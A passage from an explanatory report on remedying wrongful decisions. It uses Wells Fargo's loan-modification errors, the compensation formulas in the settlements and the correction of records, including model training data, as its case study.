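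From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo mistakenly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so never assessed them for a loan modification, according to the CFPB. A search limited to refusals would have missed these borrowers, because the bank had never refused them a modification. It later agreed to pay them about $2.4 million.

### Putting things right

A wrongly refused borrower can still suffer harm after the decision is corrected. They may have paid more for another loan, incurred late fees or lost a home, and each of these can damage a credit record that other lenders use. The organisation should also correct the records it controls and tell the credit bureaus and any other organisations that received the wrong information.

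Wells Fargo first sent cheques, mostly for between $5,000 and $15,000. Alicia Hernandez, who had lost a condominium in New Jersey, received about $15,000. In her lawsuit, she complained that the bank did not explain how it had calculated the amounts, as Shaak reports. The later settlements used a published formula. For people who lost their homes, it raised total compensation to 38% of what they had owed on the mortgage, with reductions for long periods of missed payments. Before any reduction, someone who had owed $200,000 and already received $15,000 would get another $61,000. In the second settlement, everyone received at least $14,000 more.

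How generous that was depends on which losses count. The first settlement was 37% of the expert's $50 million estimate, which included the cost of living elsewhere. The bank argued that only the lost value of the homes should count. On that basis, the maximum was $22.9 million and the settlement covered about 80% of it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Borrowers in these settlements did not have to claim for their financial losses, an advantage over Australia's first compensation scheme, where many people had to prove their losses. Paying by formula reaches people who would never fill in a form, but it can't account for unusual harm. The second settlement therefore set aside $1.45 million for severe emotional distress, which a specialist assessed individually. Of the 740 people in that group, 104 applied, and they received between $11,400 and $34,420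 each. The Ryder motion proposed payments that varied by outcome, from $1,000 for people who later obtained a modification to $19,000 for those who had sold their homes for less than they owed.

Repairing a past decision also requires staff to correct or remove its record in the organisation's own training data before anyone retrains the model. If a bank records a wrongful foreclosure as an ordinary default, a model trained on that record will learn to rate similar borrowers as bad risks, although some of them would have kept paying on modified terms.
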